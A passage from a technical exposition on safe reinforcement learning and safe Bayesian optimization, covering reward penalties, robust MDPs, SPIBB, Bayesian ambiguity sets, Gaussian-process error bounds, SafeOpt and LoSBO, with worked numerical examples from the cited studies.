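which is the most that one wrong prediction could change the value in the proof of the simulation lemma. The agent then plans as usual with the estimated probabilities and the reduced rewards.

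The other remedy is to solve a robust MDP, a decision problem in which the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal P} V_P^\pi.$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the confidence set and $V_P^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ from the starting state under model $P$. If the set is rectangular, the agent can find the worst next-state distribution for each pair separately. For an L1 set of radius $r$, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, show that the average value of the next state is at least

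$$\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')V(s') - \frac r2\Big(\max_{s'}V(s') - \min_{s'}V(s')\Big).$$

This limit is exact as long as the best next state has a probability of at least $r/2$ to give up.

The penalty is set as if a wrong prediction could lower a policy's value by the full range of possible values, while the robust MDP uses the actual values of the next states. Chow and colleagues prove that the worst-case value of a policy is never below its penalised value. In the machine example, after 20 fast steps without a breakage, the value of fast running is 4.4 under the robust MDP. The penalty is 1.25 per step, which is more than the reward, and it gives a value of −2.5, although no true value can be negative. After 200 steps without a breakage, the two methods nearly agree, with 8.8 from the robust MDP and 8.7 from the penalty. The penalty takes less computation because it leaves an ordinary planning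 problem.

### What a valid penalty guarantees

Let $V^\pi$ be the true value of a policy and $\underline V^\pi$ the pessimistic value that the agent computes with the estimated model and the penalty. Suppose that the agent raises any negative pessimistic value to zero, so that pessimistic values stay on the same scale as true ones. Wherever it doesn't need to do this,

$$V^\pi(s) - \underline V^\pi(s) = \Big[\,b(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P-\hat P\big)(s')\,\underline V^\pi(s')\Big] + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\big(V^\pi-\underline V^\pi\big)(s'),$$

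where $a$ is the action that the policy picks in $s$.

The penalty is valid if it is at least as large as the error term beside it in the brackets, whether that error is positive or negative. The brackets then contain something between 0 and $2b$. They come to zero if the model overrates the next state by the full penalty, and to $2b$ if the model underrates it by the same amount. The last term is the same gap one step later. Applying the equation again at each later step adds up the brackets along the path that the policy takes in the true environment:

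$$0 \;\le\; V^\pi(s_0) - \underline V^\pi(s_0) \;\le\; 2B(\pi), \qquad B(\pi) = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\, b(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Raising negative values to zero preserves both inequalities, since it moves $\underline V^\pi$ closer to $V^\pi$ without passing it.

Now let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest pessimistic value, and $\pi$ any policy we would like to compare it with. From the starting state,

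$$V^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; \underline V^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; \underline V^{\pi} \;\ge\; V^{\pi} - 2B(\pi).$$

The loss against the comparison policy is therefore at most twice the penalties along that policy's path, however large the penalties are elsewhere. In the machine example, slow running has no penalty, so a pessimist with a valid penalty does at least as well as slow running, however inaccurate its model of fast running is. Chow and colleagues prove the result with the best policy as the comparison. Their bound for an agent that plans without a penalty contains the largest error at any state-action pair, including pairs that the best policy never visits.

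If the penalty is too small, the inequality $V^{\hat\pi} \ge \underline V^{\hat\pi}$, which protects against disappointment, can fail. The agent chose $\hat\pi$ for its high pessimistic value, and this choice favors policies whose overestimates exceed their penalties. The inequality for the comparison policy can fail too, but that policy was not chosen for its estimated value, so selection does not favor errors in its estimate.

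If the penalty is too large, every inequality still holds, but $B(\pi)$ and the resulting bound on the loss grow in proportion to the width.

### A risky action and a safe one

Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and it succeeded in 80 per cent of the recorded cases. A safe action always gives 0.65. An L1 radius of $r$ lets up to $r/2$ of the probability move from success to failure, so the risky action's worst-case expected reward is $0.8 - r/2$. An agent that maximizes worst-case expected reward switches to the safe action once $r$ exceeds 0.3.

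A pessimist needs protection only against overestimates, so a one-sided bound is enough. Hoeffding's inequality at 95 per cent gives a lower limit of $0.8 - \sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$ after $n$ samples. This stays above 0.65 if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{2\times0.15^2} \approx 66.6,$$

so the agent needs 67 samples to keep the risky action.

| Samples | L1 radius | Worst case for the risky action | Choice |
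|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | safe |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.61 | safe |
| 67 | 0.299 | 0.6505 | risky |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.71 | risky |

With a KL bound 56 samples would do, and with a bound three times as wide as Hoeffding's the agent would need 600.

If the true success rate is 0.8, an agent that chooses the safe action loses 0.15 per decision. If the true rate is 0.55, an agent that chooses the risky action loses 0.10. No new data arrive to correct the choice, so over 1,000 decisions these losses total 150 and 100. If the true rate is 0.95 and the radius is just over 0.3, a pessimistic agent still chooses the safe action and loses 0.30 per decision. This is twice the penalty of 0.15, so a tighter proof could not remove the factor of two from the guarantee.

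With few samples, an agent can easily take a bad risky action or reject a good one. If the risky action's true success rate is 0.55, seven or more of ten tries succeed in 27 per cent of datasets, and an agent without a penalty then takes it. An agent using the Hoeffding bound avoids this error, but it would also reject the risky action after ten successes in ten tries, because the lower limit is then 0.61. The KL bound gives a lower limit of 0.74 for the same record, so an agent using it accepts the action.

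### Comparing a new policy with the current one

Many organisations already have a policy that works reasonably well, and want a new one only if it is at least as good. Work on safe policy improvement calls the existing policy the baseline. The standard test accepts a new policy $\pi$ over the baseline $\pi_B$ if

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_P^\pi \;\ge\; \max_{P\in\mathcal P}V_P^{\pi_B}.$$

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out that the test may evaluate the two policies under different models, although only one model can be true. When the error bound is large, even the baseline can fail the test against itself. Suppose the baseline takes the risky action, with an estimated success rate of 0.8 and a radius of 0.3. An identical policy would fail because its worst case, 0.65, is below the baseline's best case, 0.95.

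In one example, the agent knows the transitions in the first of two states exactly and is very unsure about those in the second. The baseline policy makes a poor choice in the first state and the best choice in the second. The best policy differs only in the first state, where it gains 1. Depending on the transition model, the best policy returns 11 or −9, while the baseline returns 10 or −10. The standard test rejects the best policy because it compares that policy's lowest return, −9, with the baseline's highest, 10. Under every model, however, the best policy returns exactly 1 more than the baseline.

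Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies under the same model and maximise the smallest improvement:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\big(V_P^\pi - V_P^{\pi_B}\big).$$

The result can never be negative, because the agent can always keep the baseline. The best policy may have to randomise. In one example with two possible models, each of the two deterministic choices gains 1 under a different model and nothing under the other, while tossing a coin to choose between them gains an average of 0.5 under both.

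The problem is NP-hard even for rectangular sets. As an approximation, the researchers set the error to zero for every action the baseline takes, which turns the problem into an ordinary robust MDP. They argue that the baseline often generated the data, so its own transitions are well known, and that errors shared by both policies mostly cancel. Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation has no proof of safety. If the baseline takes every action some of the time, the approximation sets all the errors to zero and the agent again trusts the estimated model.

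Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on a 36-state model of customers using a website, with data from random actions. Averaged over 40 runs, the approximation improved on the baseline even with few samples, while the standard test was much more conservative at those sample sizes. Planning on the estimated model without protecting against its errors could do much worse than the baseline. They also tested the approximation on buying and selling energy with a battery. They assumed the battery's physics was known, so only the transitions between 10 price levels were uncertain, rather than those at 1,000 state-action pairs. The approximation did best in most cases, but this test had only five runs, which is too few to show how often a policy fails badly.

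### Falling back on the baseline where data are scarce

SPIBB, an algorithm by Laroche and colleagues, uses a threshold of $m$ visits instead of computing a worst case. If a state-action pair appears fewer than $m$ times in the dataset, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. It assigns the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest value under the estimated model. R-max also uses a visit threshold, but treats pairs below it as highly rewarding.

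Suppose a baseline takes four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and their estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first and last actions appear in the dataset fewer times than the threshold. SPIBB keeps their probabilities at 0.1 and 0.2 and gives the other 0.7 to the third action. A variant can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so it drops the first action and gives 0.8 to the third. Only the original version has a proof of safety.

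According to that proof, if the baseline collected the data, the new policy falls short of it by at most

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac2m\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-\hat V^{\pi_B}\big)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The subtracted term is the improvement that the estimated model predicts, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return.

The main experiment used a grid of 25 states with 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. A move went in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time. The agent earned a reward of 1 at the goal. The baseline's return was 0.4, and the best possible return was 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 datasets of each size and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1 per cent.

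With a threshold of $m = 20$ visits and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term of the guarantee is 128, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million visits. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why SPIBB worked with thresholds between 5 and 100. Even the worst 1 per cent of runs generally stayed above the baseline, except when the original version used a low threshold and only 10 recorded trajectories. With $m = 20$, SPIBB was safe and still came close to the best policy on large datasets.

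The methods with theoretical widths did much worse. The robust MDP's policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal. It failed the safety test every time, so the complete algorithm would have returned the baseline. The theoretical reward penalty was about $100/\sqrt n$, which is more than the whole return until a state-action pair has 10,000 visits. A penalty of $0.003/\sqrt n$ worked well on average, although some runs with small datasets were catastrophic. With a coefficient of 0.004 the agent avoided the goal, and with 0.002 it behaved almost as if there were no penalty.

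Laroche and colleagues found the value 0.003 by trying constants between 0.0001 and 100 and measuring the resulting policies in the true environment. A designer with only a fixed dataset could not make those measurements. The constant also did not carry over well to randomly generated problems, where the penalised agent was often unsafe when the baseline was good or the dataset was small.

SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets when the baseline was poor, and planning on the estimated model did better both on average and in the worst runs. When the data came from random actions instead of the baseline, SPIBB was not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. A baseline policy seems most useful when it is already good and has produced the data.

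### Sets that leave out the true model

A confidence set that contains the true model gives a lower bound on the value of every policy at once. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that this is more than a pessimist needs. Let $\hat V$ be the value function of the robust policy that the agent finally chooses. To keep its pessimistic value from exceeding its true value, it is enough that at each state-action pair

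$$\Pr\Big(\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\sum_{s'}p(s')\hat V(s') \le \sum_{s'}P(s')\hat V(s')\;\Big|\;\text{data}\Big) \ge 1-\frac{\delta}{SA}.$$

The set only has to include a distribution that gives this one value function an average no higher than the true distribution $P$ does, so it need not include $P$ itself.

The probability here is Bayesian, as in posterior sampling. Given the data, $\hat V$ is fixed and only $P$ is uncertain, so choosing the value function from the data no longer causes the earlier difficulty. But the guarantee now depends on the prior.

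With a uniform prior and 8 successes in 10 tries, the posterior gives a 5 per cent chance that the risky action's success rate is below 0.53. A set containing only the model with a rate of 0.53 therefore gives a valid 95 per cent lower bound, even though it almost certainly excludes the true model. A Bayesian region around the posterior mean does nearly as well when there are two outcomes, but with more next states it also has to protect against value functions that the agent will never use.

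Petrik and Russell compare two Bayesian constructions. The simpler one draws models from the posterior and chooses the smallest L1 radius around their mean that contains the required share of them. The other, called RSVF, fits the set to the value function. Since the robust value function depends on the set, RSVF proceeds in rounds:

1. It builds the smallest L1 set it can that is safe for the value functions on a list.
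2. It solves the robust MDP for this set.
3. If the set is not safe for the new value function, it adds that function to the list and repeats.

The procedure may not terminate, in which case the agent can fall back on the simpler Bayesian sets.

In a test with one state and five possible next states, RSVF's lower bound exceeded the true value in 5 per cent of 200 datasets, as intended for a 95 per cent bound. The bounds from the Hoeffding sets and the simpler Bayesian sets never exceeded the true value, so those sets were wider than necessary. On the RiverSwim chain with a uniform prior, the simpler Bayesian sets gave only slightly tighter bounds than Hoeffding's, while RSVF's were much tighter. In a model of an invasive species, an informative prior based on knowledge of population growth helped both Bayesian methods. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018),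 an earlier version of the work, reported that RSVF's advantage over the simpler Bayesian sets in the species problem was almost a factor of two.

No robust method failed in either of the full decision problems, so even RSVF was too conservative. Russel and Petrik attribute this to the union bound over state-action pairs, the approximate construction of the sets, and rectangularity. The Bayesian guarantees also need enough posterior samples. In the species problem, with 40 state-action pairs and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit at each pair depended on the two or three most extreme of 1,000 samples.

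The shape of a confidence set can matter more than its confidence level. Russel and colleagues weight the errors so that probability moves less easily to or from states with extreme values. The table shows the guaranteed return on RiverSwim for different sets. A higher return means a tighter bound. The L∞ sets limit the largest error in any single probability.

| Set | 50% confidence | 95% confidence |
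|---|---|---|
| L1, Hoeffding | 498 | 490 |
| L1, Hoeffding, weighted | 1,392 | 655 |
| L∞, Hoeffding | 806 | 490 |
| L∞, Hoeffding, weighted | 12,513 | 7,156 |
| L1, Bayesian | 8,198 | 2,278 |
| L1, Bayesian, weighted | 30,015 | 21,591 |

Lowering the confidence of the Bayesian L1 set from 95 to 50 per cent multiplied the guaranteed return by 3.6. Weighting the errors multiplied it by 9.5 without lowering the confidence. Choosing the weights requires a rough estimate of the value function in advance. If the designer takes that estimate from the same data, Hoeffding's inequality no longer justifies the set's confidence level, because the inequality applies only to weights that do not depend on the data.

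### Sampling error and real change

All these radii measure sampling error, so they shrink as the dataset grows. A designer may also expect the environment to differ from the one that produced the data. For example, customers' habits may shift, or a treatment may work less well at another hospital. Petrik and colleagues allow the error bound to come from either samples or domain knowledge, but a radius that accounts for a changed environment need not shrink with more data.

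Suppose the new transition probabilities lie within L1 distance $\eta$ of the old ones, and the estimate lies within $e_n$ of the old ones after $n$ samples. The new probabilities are then within $e_n + \eta$ of the estimate. More data reduces $e_n$ but leaves $\eta$ unchanged. For the risky action with an estimated success rate of 0.8, the total radius $e_n + \eta$ must stay below 0.3.

| Allowance for change $\eta$ | Samples needed to keep the risky action |
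|---|---|
| 0 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 600 |
| 0.3 or more | no number is enough |

Cheung and colleagues add a similar constant for an optimistic agent. In a robust MDP, however, the constant makes the agent more cautious, and the agent can't find out by acting whether the caution was necessary.

The designer has to estimate $\eta$ from evidence outside the sampling formula, such as how much success rates have differed between hospitals or from year to year. Testing the model on held-out records from the same period doesn't reveal its size, because those records come from the old environment. The designer should not use a fixed radius for sampling error, however. If the radius stays at 0.35, the agent will reject the risky action even after a million samples have shown that it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

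## Keeping to safety limits with a Gaussian process model

Visit counts are of little use when states are continuous. A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so nearly every count stays at 0 or 1. The agent needs a model that generalizes from observed states to nearby ones, with a bound on its error at every state. Engineers often use a Gaussian process for this.

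### What a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process (GP) estimates an unknown function $f$ from noisy observations. The designer first chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which says how closely related the values of $f$ are at two inputs. The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and nearly 0 for inputs more than a few length scales $\ell$ apart. In a transition model, the input is the current state and action, and $f$ is the average next state, with a separate function for each coordinate. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, describe the usual arrangement in engineering. A nominal model from physics predicts most of the next state, and the GP learns the remainder, such as the effect of a moment of inertia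 that the engineers got slightly wrong.

Before any data arrive, the GP predicts 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1. After observing values $y$ at $t$ inputs, its prediction and variance are

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf k(x)^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf k(x)^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf k(x).$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values between the observed inputs, $\mathbf k(x)$ holds those between $x$ and the observed inputs, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the designer assumes. With one observation and $\lambda = 0.01$, the variance is $1 - k^2/1.01$. The standard deviation is then 0.1 at the observed input, 0.87 where the kernel has fallen to one half, and 1 far away. The standard deviation depends on the observed inputs but not on the values observed there, so surprising observations don't widen it.

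If $f$ really were a random draw from the GP's prior, the interval $\mu \pm 2\sigma$ would contain it about 95 per cent of the time at any one input. A safety limit requires more. The function is fixed, and the agent relies on the bound at every input and every step, so the designer needs a factor $\beta_t$ for which

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and } t\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

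where the probability is over the noise in the data. This is the time-uniform guarantee for visit counts, extended to all inputs.

### The formula for beta

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, take a formula from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. Written out, it is

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+K_t/\lambda\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

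The designer chooses the failure probability $\delta$ and the setting $\lambda$. The noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$, and sensor tests can often give a value for $R$. The logarithm of the determinant, or information term, measures how much the observations reveal about $f$. The agent can't know this term beforehand but can compute it at each step from the inputs it has visited. A later formula by Chowdhury and Gopalan uses the largest value the term could reach in $t$ steps, which is harder to compute and makes the bound wider.

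With $\lambda = 0.01$, $R = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, 20 observations at the same input give an information term of 7.6 and $\beta = B + 4.1$. If the 20 inputs are far apart, the information term is 92 and $\beta = B + 10.1$.

That leaves $B$, an upper limit on the norm of $f$. Every kernel comes with a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and the norm measures how complex a function is by the standards of that space. A function made up of bumps $\alpha_i k(x,x_i)$ has the norm

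$$\|f\| = \sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

A single bump of height 10 has norm 10. Suppose instead that a function takes the value 1 at one input and −1 at another. If the inputs are far enough apart that the kernel between them is practically zero, the smallest possible norm is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4. If they are close enough that the kernel between them is 0.9, the function needs bumps of height 10 and −10 at the two inputs, and its norm is 4.5. So a function that changes quickly relative to the kernel's length scale has a large norm, even if its values are small.

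The norm also depends heavily on the kernel. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) give the norm of $\sin(2\pi x)$ on the interval from −1 to 1 as 4.5, 21 or 65 under three kernels of the same family that differ in smoothness. An engineer may well know how far and how fast a quantity can change, but that doesn't determine the norm. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known ways of expressing the norm, such as an energy that gives more weight to high frequencies, and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper limit on it.

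### Guessing beta in SafeOpt

SafeOpt is a widely used algorithm for tuning a machine without ever trying a dangerous setting. It models a performance function and not a transition model: the input is a setting of the controller, and $f$ is the performance that the machine achieves with it. A setting is safe if its performance is at least $h$. The algorithm starts from a few settings known to be safe. It certifies a further setting $x'$ if some certified setting $x$ satisfies

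$$\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x) - L\,|x-x'| \ge h,$$

where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply $f$ can change. Among the certified settings that might be the best or might help to certify others, it tries the one with the widest interval.

The safety proof requires a valid $\beta$, but according to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of used a heuristic instead, such as a constant of 2, 3 or 4. If the true norm is 10, the formula for a valid $\beta$ never gives less than 10.

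They tested the constant 2 on 100 random functions with norm 10, defined between −2 and 2. For each function they generated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy observations and checked whether the bound contained the whole function. On average it failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The standard deviation would be 4,453 if the bound always failed for some functions and never for the rest, so the results are close to that extreme. A designer has only one function, so the failure rate in a particular application could be almost zero or almost one.

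Part of the failure may come from regions without data. Fiedler and colleagues drew inputs only between 0 and 1 but checked the bound over the full range. Far from any data, the interval is −2 to 2, but a function with norm 10 can reach 10.

A bound that fails somewhere does no harm if the agent never relies on it there. So they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, and it tried at least one unsafe input in 2,862 runs (28.62 per cent). That is also the worst rate in their table, so this function seems to have been the hardest of the 100. The average over all 100 functions was 3.95 per cent.

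The formula does not help if its norm is wrong. On the same function, with $\delta = 0.01$, SafeOpt had no unsafe runs when given the true norm of 10, but 1,338 when given an understated norm of 2.5. The table gives the results over all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs each. Final performance is scaled so that 0 per cent is the safety limit and 100 per cent is the true maximum.

| Bound | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
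|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula, true norm 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Formula, norm 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

The guarantee applies to each function separately, and with the understated norm the rate for the worst function is 13 times the permitted 1 per cent. The average rate is 0.86 per cent, so a designer who looked only at the average would wrongly accept the bound.

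Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt with fixed constants has worked in reported applications, and Scampicchio and colleagues consider a careful heuristic choice very useful in practice. Whether such a choice is good enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. The designer can adjust $\beta$ until crashes become rare if a crash only spoils one trial, but there is no safe way to make those adjustments if a crash would injure a patient or destroy the machine.

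### When no input qualifies as safe

The lower two rows of the table show the opposite failure. With the true norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe query in a million runs, although the guarantee would have allowed unsafe queries in 10,000 of them. But it failed to start in 30 per cent of runs with the true norm, and in 68 per cent with twice the true norm.

Suppose the starting input lies 0.4 above the safety limit. The agent may not move away from this input until the bound there shrinks below 0.4. The number of measurements this takes is given below, using the earlier settings for $\lambda$, $R$ and $\delta$ and assuming the measurements average out to the true value.

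| Bound | Measurements at the starting input |
|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 1 |
| Formula, norm 10 | 13 |
| Formula, norm 20 | 37 |

Fiedler and colleagues gave each run 20 measurements, which is realistic when every measurement means running a physical machine. An agent with so few measurements would make no progress with a norm of 20. Unlike an optimistic agent, it isn't allowed to try uncertain inputs to narrow the bound, so it can use all its measurements on an input it already knew to be safe.

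The final performance of 77 per cent understates the harm of getting stuck. Fiedler and colleagues drew each starting input from the safe interval around the function's maximum, so an agent that never moved usually had a fairly good input already. In practice, the starting point would often be worse.

### Error bounds for learned dynamics

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, compare bounds on a transition model. The state $x$ is a single number, and control input $u$ leads to the next state

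$$0.5x + u - 1 + f(x), \qquad f(x) = e^{-x^2}\sin(10x).$$

The agent knows everything except $f$, which a GP learns from up to 1,000 noisy observations. It looks for the cheapest $u$ between −2.05 and 2.05 that keeps the next state at $0.05x$ or above for every $f$ within the error bound $\eta$, with $\delta = 0.001$. Even at full control this requires

$$\eta(x) \le 1.05 + 0.45x + \mu(x).$$

With an accurate estimate, the agent can tolerate a width of about 2 at $x = 2$ but only about 0.13 at $x = -2$. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states at which some control input passes this test. It measures how often the bound lets the agent act, not how often the action turns out to be safe.

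The main competitor was Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, $\beta\sigma$. Teutsch and colleagues criticise it for treating two kinds of error as one. The estimate may be wrong because the agent has not looked near $x$, or because the observations it relies on were noisy. They show that the posterior variance splits accordingly. If $h$ is the list of weights that the estimate at $x$ gives to the observations, then

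$$\sigma^2(x) = \tilde\sigma^2(x) + \lambda\|h(x)\|^2,$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ is what would remain without noise. The new bound multiplies only $\tilde\sigma$ by the norm limit $B$, and only $\|h\|$ by a factor for the noise. To make it hold at all inputs, they apply it on a fine grid, take a union bound over the grid points, and add a small allowance for the gaps between them.

After 20 observations at one input, with $\lambda$, $R$ and $\delta$ as before and a norm of 10, the standard deviation there is 0.022, and nearly all of it is noise. The old bound multiplies it by 14.1, which gives a width of 0.32. In the new bound, the norm multiplies only the noise-free part, which is 0.0005, so it adds 0.005 to a total width of about 0.18 for an input range of length 10. The difference is even larger where the agent has no data. The estimate there contains no noise, so with $B = 1$ the new width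 is about 1, compared with 4.7 for the old one if $\lambda$ matches the true noise. In the control problem, the agent may act in about half of the states before making any observations if the width is 1, but in none of them if it is 4.7.

In the experiment, Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rate. An earlier bound by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe did better than the new one by less than 1.1 per cent when there were few data. With more data it did worse, because it contains a factor that grows with the square root of the number of observations. After 1,000 observations, the agent using the new bound could act in the most states and had the lowest costs, which were close to those of an agent that knows $f$ exactly.

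The choice of bound mattered more when the noise had heavier tails. With chi-squared noise, a version of the new bound for this class of noise ended at a success rate of 71.6 per cent. A version that requires only the variance of the noise never permitted any action. Another version, which discards extreme observations, permitted none after 50 observations.

All the bounds in the comparison use $B = 1$, which appears to be too small. Under the stated kernel, $\exp(-(x-x')^2/0.005)$, inputs 0.3 apart are practically unrelated. The function is 0.98 at $x = 0.157$ and −0.98 at $x = -0.157$, so its squared norm is at least $0.95 + 0.95$ and its norm at least 1.38. Including the other peaks of the sine wave raises this to about 2. The theorems therefore don't cover the experiment as described, and the success rate can't be used to detect that $B$ is too small. A larger $B$ would lower the success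 rates, but the ranking of the bounds may well survive, since they all use the same $B$. With $B = 2$, the agent could not act in any state before its first observation. An engineer has little chance of guessing the norm for an unknown machine, since specialists seem to have understated it here for a function they wrote down themselves.

### Replacing the norm with a Lipschitz limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the norm out of the safety decision. Their algorithm LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, requires a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After measuring $y$ at input $x$, it certifies every $x'$ for which

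$$y - E - L\,|x-x'| \ge h.$$

The true value at $x$ is at least $y - E$, and the function can fall by at most $L|x-x'|$ between $x$ and $x'$, so the guarantee holds with certainty, whatever the kernel. The GP is used only to choose which of the certified inputs to try next, so the designer can tune $\beta$ without weakening the guarantee. On the 100 test functions, LoSBO with $\beta = 2$ made no unsafe queries and failed to start in only 0.018 per cent of runs. Its final performance was 90.9 per cent, better than any version of SafeOpt in the table.

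These results assume a good value of $L$. Fiedler and colleagues computed it from the test functions, as the steepest slope plus 10 per cent. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are also usually unknown. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating $L$ from measurements does not solve this under a hard safety limit, because the measurements would already have to be safe. In a later summary for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest obtaining $L$ from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. An engineer can at least give reasons for a value of the steepest slope of a response, which is hardly possible for a norm. The noise limit may not exist at all, for example when the noise is normally distributed.

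A single Lipschitz constant can also make the bound too wide. In the control problem of Teutsch and colleagues, the steepest slope of $f$ is 10, at $x = 0$. The function is almost flat near $x = -2$, but a bound with $L = 10$ still allows for a slope of 10 there. Even without noise, the agent would need an observation within 0.013 of the state to get the width below 0.13. Separate constants for different regions would help, if the designer can justify them.

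### Estimating the norm from data

The other approach keeps the formula for $\beta$ and estimates $B$. Finite data alone can only give a lower limit on the true function's norm. Of all functions that pass through the observed points, the GP's noise-free estimate has the smallest norm, but the true function may have a narrow spike between two observations, which would make its norm larger. Any upper limit therefore needs a further assumption.

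In PACSBO, Tokmak and colleagues use random functions to supply it. They run SafeOpt on many artificial functions with known norms and train a neural network to predict the norm from two quantities: the norm of the current estimate, and how densely the agent has sampled the inputs. During the real run, they check the network's prediction against $q$ new random functions that fit the observations collected so far. The prediction has to be at least

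$$\text{average norm of the } q \text{ functions} \;+\; (\text{range of their norms})\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2q}},$$

and otherwise the algorithm generates more functions or raises the prediction. They also estimate the norm separately for the region around the data, where the function may be smoother than elsewhere.

The added margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality and covers only the error from averaging over a finite number of random functions. The designer can make this error as small as they like with more computation. The guarantee also assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least the norm of the true one. Whether this holds depends on how the designer generates the random functions, especially on the range their coefficients are drawn from, and the observations cannot confirm it. So instead of guessing the norm directly, the designer has to guess what kind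 of function the true one resembles.

Wenzel and colleagues rely on smoothness instead. They evaluate the function without noise on ever finer grids and compute the norm of the interpolating function each time. These norms rise towards the true one. If the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the squared norm still missing shrinks as a power of the grid spacing $s$. They therefore fit the curve

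$$c - c'\,s^{\,b}$$

to the squared norms and take $\sqrt c$ as the estimate. A second version adds up the expected remaining increases to obtain an upper limit.

On one-dimensional test functions with known norms, both versions were accurate to within about half a per cent. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ under the smoothest of the three kernels, the true norm is 64.69, the estimate was 64.73 and the upper limit was 65.03. In Wenzel and colleagues' table, the second version's result fell below the true norm once, at 4.49873 against 4.49880, although they write that it always gave an upper limit. The shortfall is negligible, but it shows that the "upper limit" is itself an estimate. They acknowledge that the method is partly heuristic for any finite number of points, because the theory describes only what happens as the grid becomes infinitely fine.

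They also applied the method to a controller for a chemical reactor. The function was the controller's rule, which takes a long time to compute, and they wanted to replace it with a fast approximation of known accuracy. With an estimated norm of 46 and an approximation from 50 points, the error bound held at every point they checked on a 100 by 100 grid.

The method's conditions suit this kind of problem much better than learning on a real machine, because the designer must be able to evaluate the function anywhere, safely and without noise. The method doesn't yet cover the squared exponential kernel, and it needs dense grids. The two-dimensional tests used up to 81 points per side (6,561 in total), and the same spacing in four dimensions would require about 43 million. A designer with a good simulator could estimate the norm of the simulated dynamics this way, but would still have to allow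 for the difference between the simulator and the machine.

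## Using a neural network's uncertainty as a bound

Using a Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per observation. For a million recorded transitions, this matrix has a trillion entries, so designers usually use neural networks instead. There is no formula for a network's error, so designers commonly train several networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as if it were the width of a bound.

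### What an ensemble measures

A group of networks that learn the same task is called an ensemble. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The designer sets up $N$ networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights.
2. Each network learns to predict the next state from the recorded transitions, which it sees in its own random order. It outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, so it also estimates how noisy the outcome is.
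3. At a new state and action, the agent computes all $N$ predictions and measures their spread.

For one coordinate of the next state, the variance of the combined prediction is

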